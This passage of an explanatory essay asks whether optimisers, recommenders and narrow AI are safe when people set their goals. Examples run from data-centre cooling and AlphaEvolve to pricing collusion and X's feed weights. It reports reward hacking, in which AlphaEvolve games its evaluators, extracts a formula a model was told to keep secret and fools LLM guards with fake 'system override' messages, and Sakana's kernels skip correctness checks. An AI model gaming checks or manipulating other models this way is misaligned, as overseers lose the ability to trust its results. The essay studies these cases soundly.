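The effects of excluding training data are also hard to make permanent once a developer has published a model. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found that leaving out viral proteins weakened models on those proteins and largely preserved their other abilities. They also found that further training on the missing data could restore the lost ability at modest cost.

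That makes control over access more important. Arc Institute publicly released Evo 2's weights, code and training data. This has helped many researchers build on the model, but a public release can't be recalled. If a developer wants a model to know about dangerous viruses for vaccine research, it could keep the model on its own servers and check who uses it. This would do more to prevent misuse than trying to give the model good values, which a determined user could train away.

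### Is the risk overstated?

People who think so can point out that a design is far from a working weapon. Urbina and colleagues had a list of molecules predicted to be toxic, and the predictions may be wrong. Making a molecule takes materials, equipment and skill that the software doesn't supply. GlobalSpec notes that it is unclear how the proteins in the screening study would behave in reality. Even Evo 2's expert developers, working with small and well-understood phages, failed with 94% of their designs. On this view, a lack of ideas isn't holding back would-be attackers, and restrictions mainly burden scientists who want to cure diseases.

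This is a good reason not to treat every biological model as a weapon, and AlphaMissense and AlphaGenome would be poor first targets for restrictions. It is a weaker guide to future risk, because designs are likely to fail less often as models improve, and the laboratory skill needed may fall too. If the laboratory is the main obstacle, it makes sense to put a check there. Screening DNA orders barely inconveniences honest customers, and it works whether a dangerous sequence came from a model or a textbook.

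## Is optimisation safe when people set the goal?

People give an optimiser an objective, decision variables (the numbers it may choose) and constraints (conditions every acceptable answer must meet). They can rewrite all three if they dislike the result. This works well when people quickly notice that a constraint is missing and those harmed by the omission can get it added.

### A hundred parcels

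A firm has 100 parcels and two drivers. Driver A costs 2 euros a parcel and driver B costs 3. The decision variables are *a* and *b*, the number of parcels each driver gets. The firm wants to minimise its total cost, *2a + 3b*. The constraints are that *a + b = 100* and that neither number is negative.

The cheapest plan gives A all 100 parcels and costs 200 euros. Each parcel takes six minutes, so A works for ten hours while B has nothing to do. The firm adds an eight-hour limit, *6a ≤ 480*. A can now take at most 80 parcels, B gets the other 20, and the cost rises to 220 euros.

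The solver worked correctly both times. The ten-hour day occurred because nobody had entered a time limit. The dispatcher can check the second plan without trusting the software. Since *a* = 100 − *b*, the cost always equals 200 + *b*, and the time limit requires *b* to be at least 20, so no permitted plan can cost less than 220 euros.

The way the firm writes the limit matters. If it allows overtime but adds a charge of 50 cents to the objective for every parcel A delivers beyond her 80th, moving a parcel from B to A still saves 1 euro before the charge. The solver therefore assigns A 20 extra parcels, for a total cost of 210 euros, and she works a ten-hour day again. A charge of 1.50 euros would prevent this, but only until B's rate rises to 4 euros. A hard limit holds whatever the prices are, but it may leave no solution, for instance if B can only take 15 parcels. The solver then returns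 no plan, and somebody has to decide which condition to relax, which is probably how it should be.

Optimisers also tend to use up any slack. A's new day lasts exactly 480 minutes, so if rain slows her to six and a half minutes per parcel, she finishes 40 minutes late. An experienced dispatcher would have left some room without thinking about it. The firm can do the same by setting the limit at seven and a half hours, which costs another 5 euros.

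All of this is easy to put right because A will complain on the first evening.

### Cooling a data centre

Physical plants are harder, because some limits concern things the software can only predict. A well-known example is the cooling of Google's data centres, where the software at first only recommended settings for fans and other equipment, and managers decided whether to use them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports savings of around 40% of the energy used for cooling.

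In 2018 Google let the software control the cooling in several data centres directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators suggested the change because carrying out the software's recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Much of the case for narrow AI rests on a person deciding whether to act on its output, and these operators chose to give up that role.

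Every five minutes the software collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature, and the software picks the combination that should use the least energy within the safety limits. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. Two of them work before anything changes in the building:

- The software estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
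- It checks the chosen action against limits the operators wrote, and the local control system then checks the instruction again against its own limits.

The other six deal with problems. The cloud software stays in constant contact with the plant, and monitoring checks for breaches of the limits. After a breach, the plant switches to a neutral state without any sudden change. The cooling can also run on older rules without AI, and an operator can override the software at any time.

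Google also accepted smaller savings by limiting the controller to a narrower range of settings than it might have used. At launch, energy use per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level, and nine months later it was about 30% below. One operator was surprised that the software used winter weather to make colder water than normal, which saved energy elsewhere.

These are the company's own figures. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers criticised the earlier 40% claim because it lacked peer review and nobody could reproduce it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. That doubt is about the method and has little bearing on whether the safeguards worked.

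*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Zhan et al., 2025) covers the newest comparable deployment with a published figure. It reports that the controller saved 14% to 21% of energy in a working data centre. The controller used offline reinforcement learning, which means it learned from records of past operation. This avoids one danger of learning by trial and error on live equipment, which is that the controller has to try some bad settings.

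Researchers have also worked with the equipment company Trane Technologies to test reinforcement learning on the cooling of two commercial buildings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that the designers could guarantee limits on the controller's own actions, such as the lowest permitted water temperature, by leaving forbidden settings out of its choices. They could not guarantee limits on future sensor readings, because a room might get too warm even if the controller predicted that it would stay cool enough.

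The choice between a penalty and a hard limit also arises in data centres. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a method that first trains a controller to imitate existing operation and then corrects any unsafe action before it takes effect. This method produced far fewer temperature violations than one that only adjusted the reward. Another controller in the survey measures compliance rack by rack instead of assuming an even temperature. If nine racks are at 22°C and one is at 40°C, the average is an acceptable 23.8°C even though the hottest rack may fail.

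According to the survey, evidence from real deployments has generally not kept up with the algorithms. Still, cooling suits an optimiser well under the five conditions for trusting an objective. Electricity meters measure the objective, separate sensors measure the main danger, and operators can take over before most harm is done. If the objective leaves something out, it is most likely an effect outside the building. A plant that cools by evaporation can often save electricity by using more water, and a controller that counts only electricity would not take the local river into account.

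### AlphaEvolve

The parcel solver and the cooling software choose numbers, whereas AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches among computer programs that a large language model writes. It is a useful test of whether optimisation is safe when people set the goal, because a language model is one of the least narrow kinds of software.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes how optimisation works when people set the goal. For example, a mathematician might want to join 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating any triangle or any loop of four lines.

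1. She supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, a fixed piece of code that runs a program and gives its result a score. Here the score might be the number of lines, minus a penalty for every triangle or four-line loop.
2. The language model receives some of the best programs so far and writes altered versions.
3. The evaluator runs and scores each new program.
4. The best scorers go back to the language model, and the cycle repeats.

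For hard problems, the team usually had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for a good answer. Each program might get 100 seconds to improve on the best answer so far. A call to the language model is slow and uses a lot of compute, but the program it writes can then make millions of attempts that each use very little.

Nobody needs to trust the language model in this arrangement. It can misunderstand the problem or write nonsense, and the evaluator will give the nonsense a low score. People have, in effect, moved the whole burden from the model's aims to the evaluator's code. (They also run programs that no human has read, so they need to run them somewhere isolated.)

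Optimisation towards a human-set goal works very well when the evaluator is sound. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method for this case, known since 1969. It also reports an arrangement of 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central one without overlapping. Such an arrangement is extremely hard to find but can be checked just by measuring the distances between 175,528 pairs of spheres.

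AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. The rule is short, readable code, so engineers could inspect it before using it. AlphaEvolve also sped up one important calculation by 23%, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that FM Logistic used the system to improve its routes by 10.4% over an already optimised solution, saving more than 15,000 kilometres a year. Google and its customers supplied these figures, which don't cover drivers' opinions of the new routes. Nawalgaria, a product manager at Google, announced that AlphaEvolve has been generally available on Google Cloud since July 2026. Many more people will therefore be writing evaluators.

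Mathematicians have published a more complete record that includes their failures. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of them, equalled it for 36 and fell short on a handful. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert could have found any one of these results in a few months, while his team, who weren't experts in many of the fields, needed a day or two.

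### Loopholes in the checker

A weak evaluator makes specification gaming more likely, which many researchers call reward hacking when it happens in machine learning. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes some early examples. In one, a boat in a racing game circled, collecting power-ups, and never finished the race. In another, a simulated claw hovered in front of a ball so that a human judge believed the claw was holding it.

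Georgiev and colleagues saw the same thing, which they call a "cheating phenomenon", in several of their problems. One problem was to determine whether a convex polygon can have four other corners at the same distance from each corner. Computers usually store distances to a limited number of digits, so the team's first evaluator accepted distances that were almost equal. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in practically the same place, so their distances to any other corner agreed to many decimal places, but the shape was useless as an answer.

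The team fixed this by dividing each corner's error by the square of the polygon's shortest side. If two neighbouring corners are only 0.001 apart in a polygon one unit across, the error now counts a million times as much. With this change, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner had three others at the same distance from it, but never one with four.

Other repairs also consisted of making the evaluator stricter:

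| Problem | Loophole | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Make infinitely long cylinders of equal width all touch one another | Nearly parallel cylinders, for which the calculation is inaccurate | Require every contact to lie inside a cube of side 100 |
| Find the largest sofa that fits round a corner | The sofa could cut through a wall between the moments at which the code checked it | Count only the parts that provably stay in the corridor throughout |

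AlphaEvolve's search still succeeded under the stricter sofa test. It came within 0.02% of the best possible sofa for the classic version of the problem. For a three-dimensional corridor with two turns, it found a sofa with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier candidates.

A mismatch between instructions and scoring can cause similar problems even when the system isn't exploiting a loophole. One problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that cover an *n* × *n* grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. The mathematicians told AlphaEvolve to write a program that works for every *n*, but they scored the program only on perfect squares such as 2,025. It found the optimal tiling for perfect squares but performed erratically for other values of *n*, because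 those values didn't affect the score.

The strangest cases came from experiments in which the evaluator relied on a language model. In one, AlphaEvolve had to work out a hidden mathematical function by putting simple questions to a cheap model that had access to the function. The team had instructed the model never to reveal it. AlphaEvolve found questions that made the model output the formula anyway, and the best-scoring programs then differed in how quickly they got it to do so. The team stopped this by limiting the model to yes-or-no answers, although many of those answers were wrong.

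The second experiment was a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors, one of which hid a prize of $110. AlphaEvolve found a strategy that wins the full prize every time if the guards follow the rules. But cheap language models played the guards and made mistakes on the convoluted questions, so the strategy earned only $83 on average. AlphaEvolve tried simpler wording, which raised this to $94. It then switched to fake announcements of a system override that ordered the guards to tell the truth, and these earned the full $110. Georgiev and colleagues offer no fix for this exploit. An evaluator that does arithmetic can contain mistakes, but it can't be manipulated with words, which is a good reason to keep language models out of the scoring where possible.

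A separate check is safer still, and *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a careful one. The researchers wanted a better upper bound on a number that describes how fast the work of multiplying matrices grows with their size. AlphaEvolve modified a program that searched for the bound using ordinary, slightly inexact computer arithmetic. The researchers then converted the solution to exact fractions, replaced each logarithm with a fraction on the safe side of its true value, and recalculated everything. This prevented rounding errors from making them accept a false bound, though an error in the search could still make them miss a good one.

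Few fields allow a proof of that kind. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), on another mathematical project with AlphaEvolve, describes scores that looked perfect only because the tests were weak or the scoring was faulty. The mathematicians could find these errors because they understood what the evaluator measured and rechecked it when a result looked too good.

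### Sakana's CUDA Engineer

A faulty checker is most likely to go unnoticed in commercial software. In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Japanese company, presented the AI CUDA Engineer. It uses language models and evolutionary search to speed up kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculation on graphics chips. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reports the company's claim that these kernels can run 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, a popular machine learning library.

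Sakana's evaluation code was supposed to test whether kernels were both fast and correct, but outsiders could not reproduce the claimed speed-ups. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 401* that a Twitter user examined some of the published kernels and found that the system had exploited the way the evaluation code handled memory. In a number of cases, this let a kernel avoid the correctness check altogether, so it could run faster by skipping the calculation.

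Sakana admitted the flaw within days. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, a later Sakana paper, says that existing tests for such systems have exploitable loopholes and cover too narrow a range of conditions. It introduces robust-kbench, a set of tests that measures speed and correctness under more varied conditions.

This flaw was caught mainly because Sakana had released the kernels, which meant a stranger with no stake in the result could read them. A firm using a similar system privately would have had to find the flaw itself, and might have been too pleased with the speed to look.

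Keeping some tests hidden from an optimiser can show whether it is gaming the ones it sees. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses this method on three leading models. The agents improve their code against a quick test, and the researchers then score the same code on realistic tasks they held back. If the score on the quick test rises while the score on the realistic tasks stays flat or falls, the agent has been gaming the test.

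It isn't clear that better models will solve the problem. MIRI finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often, but says that they cheat in more sophisticated ways, and describes a progression from simple exploits to deliberate cheating and even coordinated cyberattacks. Such attacks require an agent with tools and access to other computers. A parcel solver has neither, so it remains safe in the weak sense however badly somebody writes its objective. Not every system that people describe as optimising a human-set goal is safe in that sense.

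### When the owner gets exactly what he wants

In all these cases the owner lost something and had a reason to fix the software. But if a seller tells a pricing program to maximise profit and it succeeds by charging more, the loss falls on the customers, who didn't set the objective, and the seller has no reason to fix it.

Competition normally keeps prices down. Suppose two shops sell the same product. Each earns 10 a week if both charge a high price, and 6 if both charge a low price. A shop that undercuts a high-priced rival earns 15 that week, while the rival earns 2, so each is tempted to undercut. But if the rival responds with two weeks of low prices before raising its price again, the shop that undercut earns 15 + 6 + 6 = 27 over three weeks, less than the 30 it would have earned by keeping its price high, so the threat of a short price war keeps both prices high.

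Human managers who agreed on such a scheme would break competition law in most countries. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning programs would arrive at it on their own. It used Q-learning, a basic kind of reinforcement learning, in a standard economic model of firms that set prices repeatedly.

A Q-learning program keeps a table with one entry for each situation and each price it could charge. The entry estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After each round, the program updates the entry it has just used:

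*new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next situation)*

Here *α* sets how quickly the program learns and *δ* sets the weight it gives later profit. With *α* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.9, an old estimate of 100, a profit of 10 and a best next estimate of 110, the new estimate is 90 + 0.1 × (10 + 99), or 100.9. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes it tries another to test it. The formula has no term for a rival, an agreement or a punishment.

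The programs consistently learned, without communicating, to charge more than competing firms would. When one cut its price, the others lowered theirs for a while and then gradually returned to the high prices, much like the two shops. The result held when there were more firms, when their costs or demand differed, and when the market was uncertain.

These objectives were well specified from the owners' point of view, and each program did what its owner would have wanted. Aligning the programs with their owners would not make the outcome better for customers. A programmer could add a constraint against high prices, but a firm that did so alone would give up profit and get nothing in return.

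### German petrol stations

A simulation can't show that the same thing happens in real markets, which are more complex and change faster. The simulated firms also had hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Stephanie Assad and three other economists, who studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017.

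No public record showed which stations had bought the software, so the economists inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as a station starting to adjust its prices much more often. Stations that seemed to have adopted the software increased their profit margins, but only if they had competitors nearby. Where two stations shared a local market, margins rose only if both had adopted it, and the increase took about a year to appear.

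This pattern is hard to explain if the software simply predicts demand better, since that should also help a station with no competitors. The delay also fits programs that slowly learn not to undercut each other. But the economists had no access to the software, and some of the stations they classified as adopters may not have used it.

### RealPage

The largest legal case so far involves a simpler mechanism, in which competitors' data goes into the same system and no program has to learn how to punish a rival. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Prosecutors accused it of collecting confidential data from competing landlords and using it to recommend what each should charge. ProPublica reports that this allowed landlords to compete less and raise rents.

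The case also shows the limits of human review. Landlords could reject a recommended rent, but they profited from higher rents, so they had less obvious reason to intervene than a dispatcher who sees that a driver is exhausted. Some versions of the software could also accept recommendations automatically.

The U.S. government settled with RealPage in November 2025. The company agreed to stop using competitors' non-public data to set current rents and to train its models only on data at least a year old, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent*. It also had to turn off automatic acceptance unless a user chooses it. A monitor will oversee the company for three years, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price* (2025). RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, Rico (2025) wrote for the Associated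 Press. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, according to Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). Mealey's' *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026) reports that a final judgment against LivCor, one of the landlords, had followed by July.

These terms are constraints in the same sense as the eight-hour limit, except that a government had to impose them because the software's owner and users had no reason to. (Some legal definitions of AI leave out optimisation software, but competition law doesn't depend on whether a price came from AI.)

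People disagree about whether the settlement's terms will achieve much, but two commentators with opposite sympathies both expect landlords to change little. One critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* said the settlement "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy". The law firm Taft's *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* called the federal case "much ado about nothing" and told landlords they could mostly carry on as usual.

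### How common is collusion by software?

Economists and lawyers were already arguing about algorithmic collusion before the RealPage case. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) ask whether it is a real problem for competition policy and cite writers on both sides. Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke warned in 2017 that computers could inhibit competition. Thibault Schrepel's 2020 article is titled *The Fundamental Unimportance of Algorithmic Collusion for Antitrust Law*.

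The sceptics' doubts about the evidence are reasonable. The RealPage case is about sharing confidential data, an offence that existed long before pricing software, so it is weak evidence about whether programs learn to collude by themselves. The evidence on that question comes from simulations and some suggestive findings from petrol stations. Nobody has a good estimate of how many markets are affected, and most sellers that use pricing software probably still face rivals who undercut them.

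However, this kind of harm would be hard to count even if it were common. High prices have many causes, the firms may not know why their software sets the prices it does, and there are no messages between them for an investigator to find. The RealPage settlement wouldn't cover such a case. It restricts the use of competitors' private data, but the programs in the simulations needed only public prices and a record of their own profits.

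## Are recommender systems safe without alignment?

A recommender cannot stop people from switching it off, so it is safe in the weak sense. Whether it is safe in the strong sense depends largely on how its owner makes money. A program that suggests library books may share most of its code with one that fills a social media feed, but the feed's owner earns more when people keep scrolling and may have little reason to fix a harm that falls on others.

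### How a feed ranks posts

Twitter, now called X, has the best-documented feed, having published much of its code in 2023 and again in 2026. According to *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (2023), the software gathers candidate posts from several sources, ranks them with a machine learning model, and then applies filters, for example to remove posts by people the user has blocked. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes that most major platforms use this kind of design.

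In the ranking stage, the model predicts how likely this particular user is to react to each post in various ways. In 2023 it predicted 15 kinds of reaction, according to the *Engagement Weight Calculator*. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

*score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …*

Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. Suppose the candidates for one user include a photograph of a mountain and an insult aimed at a politician she supports. Counting only likes and replies:

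1. She has a 10% chance of liking the photograph and a 1% chance of replying to it. It scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.185.
2. She has a 2% chance of liking the insult and a 5% chance of replying to it. It scores 0.5 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.05 = 0.685.

The formula ranks the insult above the photograph, although she is five times as likely to like the photograph. This can happen without anyone at Twitter wanting it, because the formula gives replies a high weight and counts furious and friendly ones equally.

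The weights are settings that staff can change in minutes. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from New York University's CSMaP research centre, reports that an early version made a reply worth 27 retweets. One reader of the code reported almost the opposite, a boost of 30 for a like and only 1 for a reply. The formula was easy to miss because, as Narayanan points out, Twitter stored it separately from the code and had to publish it separately.

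### X's formula in 2026

In August 2026 X published the weights it now uses. Antipov (2026) lists them in an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like").

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
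| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

The stages are much the same as in 2023. One component collects recent posts from accounts the user follows, while others search for promising posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a programmer's walk-through of the code, counts about sixty predictions for each post. The system scores a few thousand candidates, keeps 50 and shows the user 35. The ranking model uses a design that X (2026) adapted from Grok-1, a large language model, but it outputs the probabilities of reactions instead of text.

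The weights in the table multiply predictions about what one viewer will do, not counts of what other people have done, so many people were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. The average predicted chance of a report is more than a thousand times smaller than that of a like, so a small weight on reports would have no effect on the ranking.

With the 2026 weights, the photograph scores 0.10 and the insult 0.26. If the user has a 0.002% chance of reporting the insult, which is a thousandth of her chance of liking it, its score falls by only 0.005. If she has a 0.1% chance of reporting it, its score falls by 0.234 to 0.026, and it ranks below the photograph. So the formula gives much more protection to a user who tends to report insults than to one who tends to argue with them.

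X then adjusts the scores. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and later posts keep less, down to a minimum of 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. The software also boosts a few posts by little-known authors and spreads out similar posts. These rules reduce predicted engagement somewhat, which shows that a platform can choose to limit its objective.

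Other changes reward conversation and attention more strongly. When two users follow each other, the reply weight for their original posts rises from 5 to 20. Such a post with a 3% chance of a reply therefore gets 0.60 from the reply term instead of 0.15.

X also adds 0.004 for every second it expects the user to spend looking at a post. In 2023 Narayanan had welcomed the apparent absence of such a term, because people can't help staring at trashy posts that they would never choose to share. Thirty seconds of staring would add 0.12, more than twice what a 10% chance of a like adds. (That is only arithmetic on the published weights. The real contribution depends on how the model scales its predictions.)

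### Does the user really choose?

The case for calling the ranker safe is that it only scores posts and orders them by score. It can't write posts or make anyone read them. A user can scroll past an insulting post, mute its author or close the app. X also lets users switch to a chronological feed, which shows posts from accounts they follow, newest first.

This is a good argument against loss of control, but it is less convincing about other harms, partly because the user chooses only among the posts she sees. A dispatcher who dislikes a route knows roughly what the alternatives are, but someone reading 35 posts out of millions doesn't know what the software left out, so she can't tell whether she would have preferred it.

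A user's reactions can also be a poor guide to what she wants. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* reports on research that compared users' values with those in the posts they reacted to. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but their replies were a poorer match and often went to posts that had made them angry.

Replies were the rarest and least representative reaction in that study, at only 6.8% of interactions, but they have a high weight in X's ranking. Suppose the model's predictions match people's behaviour on average, and every interaction other than a reply is a like. Replies would then strongly influence what people see next, contributing about 42% of the positive points under X's current weights and about 66% under those of 2023.

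### YouTube and Google Maps

Michele Campolo's forum essay *Thinking of tool AIs* asks what separates a recommender like YouTube's, its main example, from a tool that people are happy with. The time a user is expected to spend watching a video strongly influences its rank on YouTube, though the full formula is more complicated and mostly secret. Campolo argues that if the recommender's goal is watching time, that goal is wrong, because nobody wants a world in which people spend most of their day on YouTube.

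He then imagines that people have less willpower, and that faster computers let YouTube compare more videos and make better suggestions. People might watch almost all day. Even then, the software would not resist shutdown, acquire resources or try to improve itself. It would do great harm while remaining a tool in every respect that matters to people who worry about AGI.

A possible fix is to make recommender systems more like Drexler's AI services, which deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. YouTube could limit a session by suggesting random videos after, say, an hour. This would prevent the worst outcome without requiring a new objective.

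Campolo thinks a one-hour limit would still not be enough, because it wouldn't change what the software does during that hour. The software would go on suggesting videos similar to those the user has already watched, and the user might see little that challenges her views. A shorter limit would reduce the problem but also make the recommender less useful. With a limit of zero minutes, it would only suggest random videos.

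He contrasts this with Google Maps, which also optimises within hard constraints and is easy to shut down, but has no known side effect comparable to an echo chamber. His criteria for an idealised safe tool include constrained optimisation and no negative side effects. He considers the second much stronger and thinks it implies the first, because each variable an optimiser is free to change makes a side effect more likely. He admits that no real software is completely free of negative side effects. For example, a driver may crash while looking at the map.

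One reader objected that a YouTube as bad as the one in the thought experiment would become illegal, "and then everything would be fine". This is a fair point about the extreme case, since governments do act against products that visibly ruin lives. It applies less well to a modest harm spread over many people, because nobody can point to when the product became intolerable.

Another commenter, futo, doubted that Google Maps is a good example. If enough drivers follow it, its answers shape the city's traffic, and coordinating those answers would help it reach its goal. Each driver can check her own route, but she can't learn the overall traffic pattern from it. For example, the software might save each driver a minute by sending 2,000 cars an hour down a quiet street. Every driver would be satisfied, but the residents, who never opened the app, would have to live with the noise.

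So Google Maps differs from YouTube less in kind than Campolo suggests, although journey time is still a much closer proxy than watching time.

### When Facebook changed its proxy

Platforms have tried to find better measures. *Thinking of tool AIs* quotes Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, as saying that the company had stopped maximising clicks and no longer used time spent in the app as a criterion. He said it had also acted against clickbait and favoured posts shared by friends over posts that came directly from publishers.

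In 2018 Facebook described its new aim as "meaningful social interactions", which sounds much closer to what people value than clicks on headlines. Facebook still had to measure this with things it could count, such as comments and shares. Internal documents later made public indicated that the change favoured divisive posts, which gave politicians and publishers a reason to write more of them.

These documents are good evidence that a well-meant proxy can fail, but weaker evidence of how much the change affected users' opinions, because much else happened in American politics that year. To measure that effect, researchers need two groups of people who are alike except for their feeds.

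Published code can't replace such a test. Narayanan says outsiders need to know how the company has configured the system, what the trained models have learned, and how users and the algorithm influence each other over time. X's latest release helps greatly with the configuration, although Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* notes that the company withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether posts break its rules. Some readers of Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* doubted that outsiders could ever confirm that X runs the code it publishes.

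### Audits of what people see

Smitha Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's recommender by asking users about posts from their algorithmic feed and from the chronological feed they would otherwise have seen. The algorithm showed them more angry posts and more hostility towards the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about that side, and they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm had picked. The weight the algorithm gives to replies would be expected to produce this gap between engagement and preference.

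Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues used bots to separate the influence of YouTube's recommender from that of the user. The bots first watched the same videos as a real person. One then continued with that person's actual choices, while the others followed YouTube's recommendations. On average, the bots that followed the recommendations watched less partisan material, especially when they had copied someone who watched a lot of it. Much of the partisan viewing therefore seems to come from people looking for it.

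This result counts against the claim that YouTube traps people in echo chambers, and other studies of YouTube have also found little evidence of them. The recommender could still be harmful in ways that bots can't reveal, such as changing people's opinions or keeping them up late. The result does suggest that any harm it causes may not be the one people most often blame it for.

### A field experiment on X

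*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative test of how a recommender affects opinions. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid American X users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. They didn't need the company's cooperation because X already offered both feeds. The final survey had 4,965 respondents.

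Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers therefore studied both switching the algorithm on and switching it off, and compared each group that switched with similar users who kept their original feed.

Switching it on had these effects among people who had previously used the chronological feed:

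| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

They also gave higher priority to issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events, they found a shift of 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. That would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The change is modest, but seven weeks is a short time, and more than a tenth of the participants whose browsers the researchers could check weren't using their assigned feed.

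Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on these opinions. The sample was large enough to find one, since it had 3,759 people, about three times as many as the group in which switching the algorithm on did have an effect. Switching it on or off didn't change which party people identified with, how warmly they felt towards one party compared with the other, or how satisfied they were with their lives.

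To find out why, the researchers collected posts from the feeds of several hundred participants and lists of the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted those by traditional news organisations. People who switched it on began following conservative activists and kept following them afterwards. A user who returns to the chronological feed therefore still sees everything posted by the activists she followed because of the algorithm.

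This is a feedback loop because the system's output changes the data it uses next. The ranker uses a new follow as evidence that she likes such posts, although she might never have looked for them if it hadn't shown them to her. The loop also makes the option to switch the algorithm off less reassuring, because she would still have the list of followed accounts that the algorithm helped to shape.

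X's algorithm could have had this political effect without anyone at the company intending it. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content after its introduction in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the company. An owner could also create a slant on purpose, and this experiment can't show whether the effect was intended.

The result needs some caution. People who had chosen the chronological feed are a minority and may be unlike other users. Several of the individual effects are only moderately certain, although the combined measure is stronger evidence. Participants who had to change feeds were slightly more likely to drop out (22.7% compared with 20.9%), but the researchers' checks suggest this doesn't explain the findings. X has also changed its ranking model and weights since 2023.

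### Why do the experiments disagree?

During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. This substantially changed the political content those users saw, and they used the platforms less. The researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarisation. Many people took this as evidence that ranking has little influence on politics.

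But Meta's experiment tested only the effect of switching an algorithm off, and its result agrees with the corresponding half of the experiment on X. If people have already absorbed the algorithm's influence and follow the accounts it led them to, removing it for a few weeks won't undo that. So finding no change after removing the algorithm doesn't show that it never had an effect.

A study's results can also depend on which opinions it measures. The experiment on X changed opinions about current issues but not partisanship. University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* explains that this is likely because most people have identified with a party for years and are unlikely to change because of some posts, while many have only a weak opinion about a recent news story. Earlier studies that asked mainly about partisanship may have missed the opinions most likely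 to change.

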